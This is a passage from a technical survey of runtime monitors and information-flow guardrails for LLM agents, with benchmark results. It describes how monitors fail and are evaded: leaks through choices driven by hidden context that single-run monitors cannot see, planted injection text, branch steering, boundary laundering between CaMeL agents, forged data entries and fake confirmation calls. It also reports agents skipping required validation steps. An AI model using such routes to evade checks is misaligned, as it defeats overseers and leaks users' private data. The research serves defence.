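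Pandey and colleagues divide what a user authorizes into five concerns. The agent must stay within the task (intent), base its disclosures only on information that the purpose allows (purpose), avoid forbidden sources (provenance), keep within agreed limits on disclosure (consent) and recheck any authority delegated to it (delegation). Rules about intent, consent and delegation are safety properties, so a monitor with enough history can recognize a violation as it happens. Most provenance rules are also safety properties, and a monitor can enforce the other provenance rules with some false alarms. Purpose rules are much harder to monitor.

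### The scheduling assistant

A user asks an assistant to find a time for a team meeting and allows it to share when they are free or busy. The assistant can read the user's whole calendar, including the reason for each appointment. The times it offers may depend on when the user is free, but must not depend on why they are busy.

Now compare two situations with the same free slots:

- A busy slot is an ordinary meeting, and the assistant offers slot 10.
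- The same busy slot is a confidential interview, and the assistant offers slot 11.

In both runs, the assistant reads the calendar, works out the free times and proposes one of them, as the user asked. Both proposed slots are free, and neither message mentions an interview. Someone who saw only one run would have no reason to object. But the reason for the busy slot was the only thing that changed between the runs, so the offer must have depended on it. A colleague who knew the pattern could infer from an offer of slot 11 that the user had an interview.

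The user's rule is a *hyperproperty*, a rule about the set of all runs a system can produce. Clarkson and Schneider (2009) introduced the term in *Hyperproperties*. An ordinary policy allows or forbids each run on its own, but under a hyperproperty, whether a run is acceptable can depend on the system's other runs. One of their examples is a limit of one second on the mean response time over all runs. A system can meet this limit despite a very slow run if its other runs are fast enough.

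Pandey and colleagues write the purpose rule as a condition on every pair of runs, t and t′:

if low(t) = low(t′) and D(hi(t)) = D(hi(t′)), then α(obs(t)) = α(obs(t′))

Here low(t) is the declared purpose and other non-sensitive inputs, and hi(t) is the sensitive context, in this case the full calendar. The function D keeps only the part of that context that the purpose allows the agent to use, which is whether each slot is free. The agent's disclosure is obs(t), and α keeps the features of it that matter to the policy, such as the slots offered and any reasons given. In words, if two runs have the same purpose and the same free slots, the assistant must make the same offer in both.

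Two finite runs are enough to prove that a system breaks this rule, so the rule is a *2-safety* hyperproperty. Other rules need more runs. Clarkson and Schneider give the example of a system that splits a secret into k shares and must never output all of them across its runs. If each run reveals only one share, proving a violation takes k runs.

### Why a monitor of single runs detects none of these violations

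The central theorem of Pandey and colleagues concerns monitors that judge one run at a time and never raise a false alarm. Such a monitor detects no violation of the purpose rule. The proof is short:

1. The purpose rule forbids certain differences between runs.
2. A run considered alone can only be compared with itself, and it does not differ from itself. Every single run therefore complies with the rule.
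3. A monitor that never raises a false alarm must not flag a run that complies.
4. The monitor therefore flags no run at all, including the two runs of the scheduling assistant.

Schneider's work on enforceable policies had already shown that a monitor of this kind cannot enforce a rule that compares runs. Under the new theorem, it also cannot catch any violations without flagging some compliant runs. A longer history, better labels on the data or a more capable model would not help, because the proof does not depend on how the monitor decides.

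The theorem applies only if the agent has some freedom in what it discloses. If the user also required the assistant to offer the earliest free slot in fixed wording, a monitor could work out the correct offer from the free slots and check it in one run. Pandey and colleagues prove that monitoring single runs is sufficient whenever the other rules remove all such freedom. But useful assistants usually need to make some choices, and any choice the rules leave open could depend on private information.

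### What changes when the agent is random

Language models often choose their words partly at random, so two runs can differ when nothing has leaked. An assistant that tossed a coin between slots 10 and 11 would break the rule above, but its offers would reveal nothing about the calendar. For random agents, Pandey and colleagues therefore require that the probability of each offer stay the same for a given purpose and set of free slots, whatever the reasons for the busy slots.

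Suppose the assistant offers slot 11 in 50% of runs when the busy slot is an ordinary meeting and in 60% when it is an interview. This leaks information about why the slot is busy, but no pair of runs proves it, because either offer can occur in either situation. A monitor that sees only one run has even less evidence. An agent that ignores the reason the slot is busy can produce the same run as an agent that uses it, so the monitor has to give both the same verdict.

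Comparing many runs provides statistical evidence, but never certainty. However many runs an auditor collects, there could be a leaking agent and a harmless one whose results are almost impossible to tell apart. Li, Wang and colleagues (*PACE*, 2026) also note that a finite sample cannot conclusively prove that secret data influenced a random agent's output.

Xu (2026) proves in *The Oversight Gap* that detecting a difference of ε between the two probability distributions takes on the order of 1/ε² runs in each situation. That is on the order of a hundred runs for the gap between 50% and 60%, and ten thousand for a gap of one percentage point.

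### Six guardrails and nine judges

Pandey and colleagues split their five concerns into eight classes of failure and estimated how many of these classes each of six existing guardrails could detect.

| Guardrail | What it observes | Classes covered, out of 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Approval of each tool call | The current action, shown to a person | 0 |
| Task Shield | The action and the user's goal | 1 |
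| RTBAS | Labels that track how data affects later actions | 3 |
| CaMeL | Data flow, control flow and permissions | 5 |
| Fides | Secrecy and trust labels on data | 7 |
| SAFEFLOW | Secrecy and trust labels, and the origin of data | 7 |

None of the six guardrails covers the scheduling assistant's kind of failure, because none compares two runs with the same purpose. The researchers assessed the guardrails from their published designs rather than by running them. They assumed each had the strongest abilities its design could support, then used a logic solver to search small models for failures that a monitor with those abilities would miss. The real software may therefore catch less than the table suggests. By the theorem, a guardrail could catch the scheduling failure only by comparing runs or accepting false alarms.

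The researchers also built the scheduling task in LangGraph, with a guard that checked tool permissions, purpose labels, provenance and consent for each action. The guard approved all three steps in both situations, even though the assistant offered different slots. The researchers point out that a harmless tie-break, a deliberate choice or a planted instruction could have caused the difference, and checking each action separately cannot show which one did.

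Nine language models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, then judged the assistant's runs one action at a time. The researchers used ten versions of the scenario and repeated each three times. Eight of the models never blocked an action. The ninth, Kimi-K2.6, blocked an action in 3 of 30 trials, not much more than the 1 in 30 for harmless runs. When the agent committed an obvious violation by forwarding information to an outsider, all nine models blocked it in every trial, so they were not simply lenient.

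When the same models saw both runs together, eight flagged the violation in all 30 trials and Llama-4-Maverick flagged it in 17. Most current models can therefore spot the dependence once they have the evidence. However, the published counts for this test cover only pairs that broke the rule, so they do not measure how often the models would flag a harmless difference.

### Does a well-behaved model leak?

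An agent that can leak may never do so. Pandey and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4.6 on three of their classes and found no failures. In 10 runs with a planted instruction to forward its output to someone else, it refused every time. In 10 runs with narrow limits on sharing, it stayed within them. In 80 runs of the scheduling task, the hidden reason did not affect the slots it offered.

Because the samples are small, the failure rate could, with 95% confidence, be as high as 26% for each of the first two tests and 3.7% for the scheduling task. The 3.7% figure is also hard to interpret because it is a rate per run, and no single run contains the violation.

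The researchers at first thought they had found a leak in the scheduling task, because their analysis program had counted a word that happened to differ between the two groups of messages. The offered slots were identical in both groups. The result of a comparison therefore depends heavily on α, the choice of which differences matter.

The audit is good evidence that a capable model can often be trusted with such a task, but it is not a guarantee. Auditors would have to repeat the comparison for each new version of the model.

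### What a developer can do instead

The theorem does not rule out monitors that raise false alarms. In the extreme case, a monitor could block every disclosure once the agent has read private information. The scheduling assistant has to read the calendar before it can propose a time, so this monitor would block every proposal. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025), which introduced Fides, rejects this level of protection as "too restrictive". Fides stops an agent from copying secret data into a message, but an observer may still learn something from which tools the agent calls and in what order.

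Less drastic compromises may work in some cases. A monitor that is wrong once in a million runs falls outside the theorem, and Xu shows that the usefulness of such monitors depends on how different leaking runs look. The measure is balanced accuracy, the average of the share of leaks blocked and the share of clean runs approved, for which guessing gives 50%. For any monitor that sees one run,

balanced accuracy ≤ ½ + ½ TV

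where TV is 0 if leaking and clean runs follow the same distribution, and 1 if they never overlap. The scheduling assistant is probably close to 0, because slot 11 looks as natural as slot 10.

Xu tested this with a shared service in which the assistant might reveal another customer's data. In the easiest version, the leaked value was of the wrong type, such as a blood type given as a delivery address. A 20-line program caught every case, but nine language models averaged only 60.9% balanced accuracy. These were older models, such as GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4. Newer ones may use the available evidence better, but no model can exceed the bound.

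Comparing runs avoids that limit. In the hardest version of Xu's test, models still scored 50.4% when asked to imagine a second run. They scored 90.0% when given a real second run, with the other customer's data changed, and an explicit rule for comparing the two. The results depended heavily on what the rule compared. A rule that looked only at the requested value caught 99.7% of leaks in that value but 1.4% of leaks in a passing remark. A rule that looked at any difference caught 90.4% of leaks in the remark but also flagged 75.7% of clean traffic.

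At least one defence, *MELON* (Zhu, Yang and colleagues, 2025), already compares two executions during a run, but it does so to detect prompt injection. It runs the model again on the recorded tool results with the user's task hidden. If the model proposes similar tool calls in both runs, the call probably came from planted text. A monitor for the purpose rule would instead need to raise an alarm when the outputs differ. It would also need to change the private information and rerun the agent, which is difficult if the actions are irreversible and no safe copy of the environment exists.

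Developers can also prevent the leak instead of detecting it. If the part of the system that makes the offer receives only the free and busy times, the offer cannot depend on the reasons. Pandey and colleagues note that this may require an extra execution and gives up any benefit from the hidden information. Restricting the input is still the most convincing solution for the scheduling assistant, because the developer knows in advance which part of the calendar the task needs. It would be harder to apply to an email thread that mixes permitted and forbidden information in the same sentences.

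Many tasks need none of this, because policies such as spending caps concern single runs. A monitor that keeps the right history can handle seven of the eight classes, including the calendar agent's excessive disclosures. The theorem is a reason to doubt claims that a guardrail protects private information completely, but it doesn't justify abandoning guardrails.

### From one agent to several

Pandey and colleagues studied a single agent, so their failure rates don't measure how often AutoGen teams fail. Their proof still applies to teams because a team's run, although it may contain messages and tool calls from many agents, is one run and cannot differ from itself. Even a monitor that saw everything the team did could not detect a violation of the purpose rule without risking false alarms.

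Checking some rules also requires the agents' combined record. The mission-level rules for surveillance swarms in *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance for LLM-Assisted ISR Swarms over a Verification-Aware Fabric* (2026) are an example. Even a combined record does not replace a comparison between runs.

Such comparisons are possible for systems with several models. *CascadeLedger* (2026) describes an audit that replays a request with the same visible information and random seed, but changes one hidden field at a time. If the system acts differently before it is allowed to see that field, the audit reports a violation, even if the log does not record the access.

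A team could also divide the scheduling task so that one agent reads the calendar and another, which sees only the free times, makes the offer. This prevents the leak if ordinary code extracts the free times. If a model lists them instead, the reasons could influence the list, for example by leading the model to put slot 11 ahead of slot 10. The second agent could then pass on the leak without seeing the calendar.

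## Rules that check each action against the history of the run

The calendar agent in Pandey and colleagues' test stayed within its user's consent only when a guard added up its earlier disclosures. Many everyday rules also depend on what has already happened in a run. For example, a shop may issue refunds only after checking who the customer is. Since 2025, several research groups have built runtime monitors that enforce such rules on agents. They have tested these monitors mainly on single agents, so the results are evidence about the method rather than about AutoGen teams.

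### One rule, action by action

The framework passes each proposed tool call to the monitor, which checks whether the call would break a rule, given its record of the run so far. If the call passes, the framework runs the tool, and the monitor adds the call and its result to the record. Otherwise, the tool does not run, and the agent usually receives an error message.

The record of a run can be a full list of calls and results, or something much smaller. *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo, 2026) compiles each rule into a finite-state machine, so the monitor needs to store only the machine's current state, some counters and a few facts, such as the caller's identity.

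*Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang et al., 2025) gives a typical ordering rule from τ-bench, a benchmark of simulated customer-service tasks in which a language model plays the customer. The shop's agent must identify the customer, by email address or by name and zip code, before doing anything else. The paper's monitor, Agent-C, lets the agent read an order only if an earlier identification call succeeded, the customer ID it returned matches the order's owner, and the order exists.

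In one test, a customer called Aarav Anderson gives an order number and asks to exchange two tea kettles. The agent runs on Qwen3-8B, a small open model.

1. The agent proposes to read the order. The record contains no identification, and no later call can put one before this call. Agent-C rejects it, so the order details never reach the agent.
2. The agent proposes to look up the customer by name and zip code. This call needs no earlier step, so it runs. The record now contains the call and the customer ID it returned.
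3. The agent proposes to read the order again. Agent-C finds the successful identification, checks in the shop's database that this customer owns the order, and allows the call.
4. Before the agent can change the order, the record must also contain a call to a tool named "action_confirmed", which notes that the customer has agreed.

The agent completed the exchange. Under DynaGuard, a guardrail that uses a language model to judge each call, the agent read the order without identifying anyone and disclosed the details.

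Checking the order of calls is not always enough. In another test, a customer who had identified herself correctly asked to return a laptop from someone else's order. Agent-C compared the two customer IDs and blocked the agent from reading the order. The version of the rules the researchers wrote for AgentSpec did not compare the IDs, so it let the agent try to read the order.

### AgentSpec: triggers, conditions and responses

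An AgentSpec rule names an event that triggers it, the conditions to check and the response. In Wang and colleagues' example, a user asks an agent to send $100 to Bob. The rule triggers on any transfer, checks whether the recipient is outside the user's verified family and, if so, asks the user to approve. AgentSpec can also end the run, carry out a preset action or have the model review its own plan, which returns the decision to a model.

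Each condition is a short Python function. In the formal definition, it can read the user's request and the whole trajectory so far. The rule language has no operators for "before" or "after", so a developer who wants an ordering rule has to write code that searches the history. The rules printed in the paper check only the current action or state of the environment.

Wang and colleagues tested AgentSpec on code execution, a simulated household robot and self-driving software. They do not name the model behind the code and household agents. The code agent received 750 risky instructions and tried to run a program in 422 cases. The rules flagged 333 of these programs, or 79%. Of the programs that were not flagged, 58 lacked the flaw that the instruction asked for. Excluding those raises the share to 91%, which fits the published figure of "over 90%". The researchers inspected the flagged programs,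 judged a sixth of them harmless and let those run.

With AgentSpec, the household robot carried out no hazardous instructions in any of the ten categories, compared with as much as 79% without it. Its success rate on safe tasks fell from 58.6% to 54.3%. The self-driving software obeyed the law in all eight test scenarios. But the researchers wrote the rules for code and for the household robot to cover the kinds of risk in each benchmark. The results therefore show that AgentSpec can express such rules and apply them reliably, but not that it would stop a hazard nobody had listed.

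The checks took 1 to 3 milliseconds, while the average run took 25 seconds for the code agent and 10 seconds for the robot. Waiting for a user's answer or a model's review takes longer. Wang and colleagues also explain that AgentSpec would attach to AutoGen at the function that handles an agent's tool calls, but they report no test of this.

### Agent-C: checking calls as the model writes them

In Agent-C's rule language, the operator "Before" requires an earlier call, such as opening a file before reading it, and "After" requires a later one, such as closing the file. "Seq" requires two calls in a given order, "Exists" requires a call to occur at least once, and "Forall" restricts every use of a tool. Rules can refer to a call's arguments and, within limits, to the results of earlier calls. They can also use facts from the tools' databases, which Agent-C reads through functions that the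 tool developers supply.

The record lists every call with its arguments, its result and the relevant database facts just before the call. To test a proposed call, Agent-C adds it to the record and translates the record and the rules into logical formulas. It then uses Z3, a program that decides whether a set of formulas can all be true together, to check whether the run could still comply with the rules. A missing "Before" step makes compliance impossible, but a missing "After" step doesn't, because the agent can still take it. Agent-C therefore checks again when the agent tries to finish.

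Agent-C accepts a call only if Z3 finds that compliance is still possible. If Z3 reaches its two-minute limit without an answer, Agent-C rejects the call, so a timeout can block legitimate work but cannot let a violation through.

With open models, Agent-C checks each tool call as the model generates it. The model generates the tool's name and then the arguments, and Agent-C checks the type of each argument as it appears, then uses Z3 to test the completed call. If the call fails, Agent-C deletes it from the model's output and has the model generate a different one. Companies that sell access to closed models do not expose the probabilities this method requires, so with those models Agent-C rejects the whole call and prompts the model again. Qwen3-8B completed 42.1% of retail tasks with the first method and 36.5% with the second. The second method also used more tokens, but both enforced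 the rules equally well.

The main tests used 115 retail tasks and 50 airline tasks from τ-bench. Kamath and colleagues added 17 adversarial tasks for each domain, in which the customer asks for something the policy forbids. In the table, "kept rules" is the share of ordinary tasks without a violation, and "kept rules and finished" is the share in which the agent also completed the task. "Harm" is the share of adversarial retail tasks in which the customer got the forbidden result.

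| Model and monitor | Retail: kept rules | Retail: kept rules and finished | Airline: kept rules | Airline: kept rules and finished | Retail: harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, none | 37.7% | 25.5% | 35.3% | 17.3% | 13.7% |
| Qwen3-32B, AgentSpec | 84.1% | 37.4% | 79.3% | 38.7% | 2.0% |
| Qwen3-32B, Agent-C | 100% | 53.3% | 100% | 35.8% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, none | 93.0% | 76.5% | 70.0% | 42.0% | 29.4% |
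| Claude Sonnet 4.5, Agent-C | 100% | 80.5% | 100% | 43.5% | 0% |
| GPT-5, none | 91.9% | 71.0% | 71.3% | 38.0% | 3.9% |
| GPT-5, Agent-C | 100% | 73.6% | 100% | 42.8% | 0% |

Qwen3-32B took an average of 480 seconds per ordinary task with Agent-C, 409 with AgentSpec and 333 with no monitor. The developers of both closed models have since replaced them, so the rows without a monitor probably overstate how often a current model would break these rules.

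### What "100% conformance, 0% harm" covers

Kamath and colleagues prove that Agent-C never lets through a call that would make compliance with its rules impossible, and that every run that ends normally complies. The 100% is therefore what a working implementation should score, much like Soteria's record of no violations. The guarantee holds for any model, including one trying to break the rules, which is an advantage over relying on a model that behaves well in tests.

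The proof does not cover runs that end in an error. If the agent stops before taking a required later step, Agent-C can mark the ending as an error but cannot make the agent take the step. The proof also assumes that the functions reading the databases are correct and that no other process changes the data in the meantime. A shop with several agents working on the same orders could easily violate the second assumption.

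A more practical weakness of the rules about customer consent is that the agent itself makes the call that records the customer's consent. Agent-C can verify that this call came before the exchange, but not that the customer agreed. An agent that misread the conversation could record consent the customer never gave, and the run would still count as compliant. A stronger version would take the confirmation directly from the customer, for example through a button that the agent cannot press.

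Agent-C also checks only tool calls, not the content of messages, so it would not stop an agent from promising a refund that the policy forbids.

The 0% for harm comes from 34 adversarial tasks. The researchers listed the harmful calls for each task by hand. The attacker in these tasks is the customer, who argues with the agent or claims to own someone else's account. None of the tasks involves text planted in a web page or database, or a request passed from one agent to another. Agent-C's rules would still apply to the resulting calls, but they would stop an attack only if it required a call that a rule forbids.

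### VIGIL: rules over whole runs of agent skills

Agents increasingly rely on *skills*, reusable packages of instructions, scripts and tools, often from another company. A skill's documentation usually contains rules, such as asking for confirmation before deleting anything. *VIGIL* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) turns these written rules into checks on the whole run.

The main example is a task that processes video from a moving car. One skill estimates the camera's motion, and another uses the estimate to pick out moving objects. The rules require a validation step before any skill uses such an intermediate result. In a recorded run, every call looked normal and the final output passed the agent's format check, but the agent never validated the motion estimate.

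VIGIL's language has six main forms of rule:

- **Absence:** an action never happens.
- **Precedence:** an action happens only after another.
- **Response:** an action is always followed by another.
- **Bounded response:** the second action comes within a set number of steps.
- **Resolution:** every problem is resolved by the end of the run, and only the final state counts.
- **Until:** after some trigger, an action is forbidden until another action clears the way.

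Rules can also require two steps to involve the same object. In the video task, validating the final output does not count as validating the motion estimate.

VIGIL converts each tool call into a standard entry with the action, its named arguments, whether it succeeded and a limited portion of the output. It treats the record as complete, so it assumes that any missing step did not happen. The Z3 solver then tests whether the recorded facts contradict the rule. If they do, Z3 identifies a smallest set of conditions that cannot all hold together, which points to the call at fault. During a run, VIGIL can block an action that is forbidden or lacks a required earlier step. If a rule requires a later step, VIGIL checks for that step when the run ends.

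The main test used 152 recorded runs, of which 72 broke a rule. Some of the runs came from an existing collection, and the researchers produced the others with Claude Sonnet 4.6. They compared VIGIL with AgentSpec, with a tool-permission system called Progent, and with Claude Opus 4.6 judging each whole run.

| Monitor | Violations caught, out of 72 | False alarms, out of 80 |
|---|---|---|
| VIGIL | 69 | 8 |
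| Claude Opus 4.6 as judge | 48 | 5 |
| Progent | 40 | 47 |
| AgentSpec | 34 | 12 |

VIGIL's false-alarm rate was exactly 10%, although the abstract puts it "below 10%".

Two choices in the test favoured VIGIL. Li and colleagues kept a violation only if they could identify it from the recorded run, so the test left out violations that a monitor of this type cannot detect. They also gave AgentSpec no memory of earlier steps, although its conditions can in principle read the trajectory. On two other benchmarks, where a single action usually reveals the violation, VIGIL barely beat the best alternative. On one of them, the prompt-injection benchmark AgentDojo, it scored 94.2%, compared with 94.1% for the model judge.

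In one case, VIGIL missed a violation because the record was incomplete. An agent ran a script that created an archive and then deleted the original file, without the required integrity check in between. Both steps took place inside the script, so the record contained only one call.

Li and colleagues also ran VIGIL on 216 executions of publicly available skills. It raised 44 alerts, and they confirmed 34 of them as violations. In one case, a Databricks skill included an instruction to stop if a command-line tool was out of date, but other skills in the package did not repeat it. An agent continued after its version check failed. In another case, NVIDIA's skills set no limit on retries, and an agent kept submitting expensive computing jobs. NVIDIA acknowledged the problem, which was a gap in the written rules rather than a fault of the agent.

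VIGIL took an average of 4.4 seconds per run. Translating the rules with a language model took 4.1 seconds, and the Z3 check took 0.27 seconds. A developer could save and reuse the translated rules. The tests measured detection in recorded or simulated runs, not how often tasks succeed when VIGIL blocks live actions.

### What the existing benchmarks can test

*Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues, 2026) tested how well rules about history do on standard collections of attacks. The study replayed recorded runs through MonPoly, an established monitor for rules about time and data, without running any agents. It used AgentDojo runs with GPT-4o and 483 attacks from STAC, a benchmark in which calls that look harmless individually combine to cause harm.

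The researchers wrote five general rules, each requiring an earlier approval for one type of risky action: destroying data, disabling protections, moving money, sending information out, or changing a device or setting. The rules flagged 70.1% of the successful AgentDojo attacks and 71.8% of the STAC attacks, but also 29.3% of the 123 harmless AgentDojo runs. In the banking tasks, they flagged 79.2% of the harmless runs, because those tasks routinely involve moving money.

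These rules did no better than a list of keywords would have. None of the AgentDojo runs contains an approval, so a rule that requires an earlier approval flags every action of the risky type, regardless of the earlier steps. The same is true of nearly all the STAC attacks. The table shows how often three benchmarks, including the agent-safety collection R-Judge, record the information such rules need.

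| Information in the record | AgentDojo | STAC | R-Judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit approval | 0% | 1.2% | 0.4% |
| Confirmation from the user | 4.6% | 16.4% | 0% |
| Recipient or payee | 38.8% | 58.4% | 5.8% |
| Object of the action | 36.4% | 34.2% | 47.3% |
| Time of each step | None | None | None |
| State before and after | None | None | None |

Better recording alone would not solve this. Each AgentDojo run has only one user message, at the start, so the user never has a chance to approve anything. In STAC, users sometimes give permission in their messages, but they do so before the harmful step in only 0.6% of the attacks. In τ-bench, the user gives permission before the first change to the data in 52.5% of 1,980 recorded runs. But τ-bench has no labelled attacks, so Kekatos and colleagues could not measure detection on it. They recommend a benchmark that combines τ-bench's conversations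 with AgentDojo's attacks.

The poor result for general rules is therefore mostly evidence about the benchmarks. The test contained almost no approvals to check, so it does not show that checking for them is useless. The result also means a high score on AgentDojo is weak evidence that a monitor uses history well. The near tie between VIGIL and the model judge on AgentDojo fits this explanation.

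When the record in the study did contain relevant history, a monitor that used it raised fewer false alarms. In the banking tasks, a rule that flagged every transfer raised false alarms in 44% of harmless runs. A rule that flagged only transfers to payees absent from earlier account data reduced this to 24%, but detection fell from 79.2% to 70%. There were only 25 harmless banking runs, so the exact size of the reduction in false alarms is uncertain.

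That extra precision depends on a trustworthy record. When the researchers added text that imitated an entry in the account data, the payee rule missed 94% of the transfers it had previously caught. They fixed this by accepting a payee only if it came from a lookup the agent had actually made. The fix stopped all the imitations they tried and did not change detection or false alarms. It would not help if an attacker controlled the data source.

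Approvals raise a similar problem. In one STAC attack, the agent called a tool named "confirm_for_deletion" and then deleted the data. The monitor counted the first call as an approval and raised no alarm. As with Agent-C's confirmation tool, the recorded call did not prove that a person had agreed.

Rules of this type cannot detect some kinds of harm. On R-Judge, the general rules flagged 23.6% of unsafe records and 16.3% of safe ones. Most of the unsafe records involved message content, such as bad advice or private information, rather than a forbidden sequence of actions.

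### Who writes the rules

All the results so far depend on having the right rules. People wrote the rules in the main tests of AgentSpec and Agent-C, and both teams also tried having a language model write them.

Wang and colleagues gave OpenAI's o1 a description of each agent and its tools, along with sample rules. For the code and household agents, they also supplied a tenth of the risky cases. The rules o1 wrote stopped 87% of the risky code and prevented violations in five of the eight driving scenarios. The paper also says the rules for the household robot stopped 95.56% of risky cases, but this is probably a mistake, because it gives the same figure for precision (the share of alarms that were correct) and 70.96% for recall (the share of risky cases caught).

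Some of o1's rules were too narrow. One protected only the system files named in the examples, not similar ones. Another limited the car's speed in bad weather, but only in the fast lane. Other rules were too broad, such as a ban on pouring any liquid, which would stop the robot from watering a plant. VIGIL's translator also made a rule too broad when it dropped the word "bulk" from a rule about bulk calendar changes, so VIGIL raised an alarm when an agent moved a single appointment.

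Kamath and colleagues report better results. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote a full set of retail rules, and Qwen3-8B scored exactly the same with them as with the hand-written ones. But this test used only ordinary tasks, in which a missing restriction may never matter. They publish two versions of the rule for reading a customer's details and call both correct, but the generated one is looser. As printed, it requires only that some identification succeeded, whereas the hand-written rule requires the customer's ID to match the one returned by the identification step. Unless another rule or the tool itself prevented it, a customer who had passed identification could read another customer's details.

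People make such mistakes too. The shop's policy allows refunds to the original payment method or to a gift card already in the customer's account. The printed Agent-C rule accepts any payment method whose identifier contains "gift_card", without checking whose card it is. A monitor that enforced this rule perfectly would report full compliance even if a refund went to another customer's gift card.

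*Toward Safe LLM Agents*, the August 2026 survey, calls writing specifications the main bottleneck. The low rate of correct translations it cites comes from a test that used a language for whole planning problems. Translating into that language may be harder than filling in a short rule about two tool calls. The rate is a good reason to check generated rules, but it does not show how many of Agent-C's or VIGIL's rules would be wrong.

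Testing can find some of these errors. In *MENTOR* (Anand, Chatzi and colleagues, 2026), one model translates a company manual into rules while another writes sample runs and labels them as allowed or forbidden. A program compares the rules' results with the labels, and the models resolve any disagreements by going back to the manual. The researchers point out that agreement is only evidence that the translation is right. If both models misread the same sentence, the test will not reveal the error.

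Xiao and colleagues add a check for rules that conflict, for example because no sequence of actions could satisfy them all. They also separate what the agent must do from what it may assume about its surroundings. If a policy service fails to supply valid authorization data, their monitor reports a failed assumption rather than a violation by the agent. Neither check can detect a rule that is consistent but wrong, so someone who understands the policy still has to read the result.

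### Safe actions and finished tasks

Even a correct rule can leave the user without a result. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* uses the term "verifier tax" for the gap between blocking unsafe actions and completing tasks safely. It recommends measuring the *safe success rate*, the share of all tasks that an agent completes correctly without breaking a rule. In the τ-bench study that the term comes from, this rate was below 5% in most settings.

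Agent-C's results on the same benchmark are much better, because it measures tasks finished within the rules, which is essentially the safe success rate. The gap is still visible on the airline tasks, where Agent-C raised the share of Claude Sonnet 4.5's runs that kept the rules from 70% to 100%, but raised the share that also finished the task only from 42% to 43.5%. Almost all the runs that would have broken a rule instead failed safely. With Qwen3-32B on the retail tasks, however, the safe success rate doubled.

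The size of the gap therefore varies widely. One possible reason is that Agent-C, after blocking an action, reports the failure to the model and makes it try again. The studies also used different models and rules, so the comparison does not isolate the cause. The survey gives seven of its nine main conclusions the lowest grade of certainty. It rates runtime monitoring as the most mature way to enforce rules on agents, but finds that existing guarantees cover only single steps or short stretches of a run.

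Anand and colleagues argue that a monitor should also tell the agent what to do next. In their example, a company's travel manual requires the agent to check the distance before booking, forbids flights under 500 km, and allows business class only for urgent trips when economy is full. Without this guidance, agents often made up an urgent reason or never booked anything.

For each stage of the task, MENTOR works out in advance which calls would make compliance impossible and which would bring the task closer to completion. If the agent tries to book a train before checking the distance, MENTOR blocks the booking and advises it to check. It also prevents the agent from finishing until the trip is booked. Across three benchmarks, small open models using MENTOR followed procedures better than commercial models without it. But MENTOR relies on a language model to interpret the task and some of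 the tool results, so a misreading can still lead it to allow the wrong call.

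## Tracking what influenced an action across agents

A monitor that checks only the order of calls can show that a team of agents queried the applicant database before it sent an email, but not whether text in the database prompted the email or whether the email contains applicants' details. Both questions concern the email's provenance, the record of what influenced it. Teams easily lose this record because one agent's tool result can become part of another agent's instructions.

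### CaMeL: planning before reading

CaMeL, a defence that Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues published in 2025, protects a single agent by dividing its work into three parts:

- **The planning model** reads the user's request and the tool descriptions, then writes a short Python program that calls the tools. It never reads what the tools return.
- **The quarantined model** reads untrusted data and returns values, such as a summary or an address found in an email. It has no tools.
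- **The interpreter** runs the program, records which values each new value came from, and checks security policies before each tool call.

Suppose a user asks for a web page to be summarized and the summary sent to Julie on Slack. The program fetches the page, has the quarantined model summarize it and sends Julie the result. If the page contains an instruction to email a stranger, the quarantined model may follow it, but it can only return a bad summary. The program has no email step, and the planning model never reads the page, so the page cannot cause it to add one.

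The security policies cover what goes into each call. For example, a policy can forbid emailing private data to anyone who isn't allowed to read it. The interpreter can apply this policy because it has recorded where the data came from.

### Control-flow integrity

Peters-Gill and colleagues define a *control-flow plan* as a program, fixed in advance, that determines which tools run and in what order for any tool results. An agent or a team has *control-flow integrity* if it follows a plan that depends only on the user's instruction and other trusted information. The plan can contain branches, so untrusted data may affect which planned steps run, but it cannot add new ones.

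Control-flow integrity does not prevent all attacks. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) distinguish it from data-flow security, which means that untrusted data cannot manipulate the arguments of calls or the values that determine which branch the plan takes. They adapted CaMeL to agents that operate a computer through its screen. The agents' plans included a step for closing cookie notices, so an advertisement disguised as a cookie notice could get the agent to click on it, an attack the researchers call *branch steering*. In the applicant task, planted text could similarly make the quarantined model praise one applicant without changing the plan.

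### Three protected agents and one leak

Peters-Gill and colleagues gave each agent in the applicant task its own CaMeL, with GPT-5.2 as both the planning and the quarantined model. They set no security policies, so the experiment tested only control-flow integrity. The planted sentence in the database asked for the applicants' data to go to an outside address. The attack then worked as follows:

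1. The database agent's planning model writes a program with a single query. The rows, including the planted sentence, go into a variable that the planning model never reads.
2. The orchestrator's program stores the database agent's answer in another variable and has the quarantined model summarize it. The planted sentence survives in the summary.
3. The program inserts the summary into a message asking the notification agent to send it to Julie.
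4. The notification agent treats the orchestrator as its user, so its planning model reads the whole message as a trusted instruction. It writes a program that sends Julie the summary on Slack and emails the data to the outside address.

Each agent followed a plan based on instructions it regarded as trusted. But the team as a whole lacked control-flow integrity, because text from the database had changed the notification agent's plan. Peters-Gill and colleagues call this *boundary laundering*, meaning that data one agent treats as untrusted becomes trusted when it reaches the next.

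Protecting each agent separately stops some attacks on multi-agent systems. In the OMNI-LEAK attack, text in a public table leads the database agent to fetch private records. When Peters-Gill and colleagues gave every agent in that system its own CaMeL, the attack failed in all five trials and the system still answered ordinary questions correctly. Five trials are very few, but the result is expected, because under CaMeL the database agent's planning model never reads the public table.

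### When separate protection fails to compose

Peters-Gill and colleagues also prove that the problem extends beyond one task. Their theorem covers teams arranged as a tree, in which every agent except the top one has a single parent that calls it as a tool. If such a team has at least two agents and at least one tool returns untrusted data, the team lacks control-flow integrity even if each agent has it individually.

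The theorem makes two assumptions about how flexible the agents are:

1. For any tool an agent has, some instruction makes the agent call that tool and return the result.
2. For any two of an agent's tools, some instruction makes the agent call the first, with any given arguments, and then call the second with arguments that depend on the first result. Child agents count as tools, and the two tools may be the same.

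Let A be the agent whose tool returns untrusted data. Because the team has at least two agents, A has a child or a parent.

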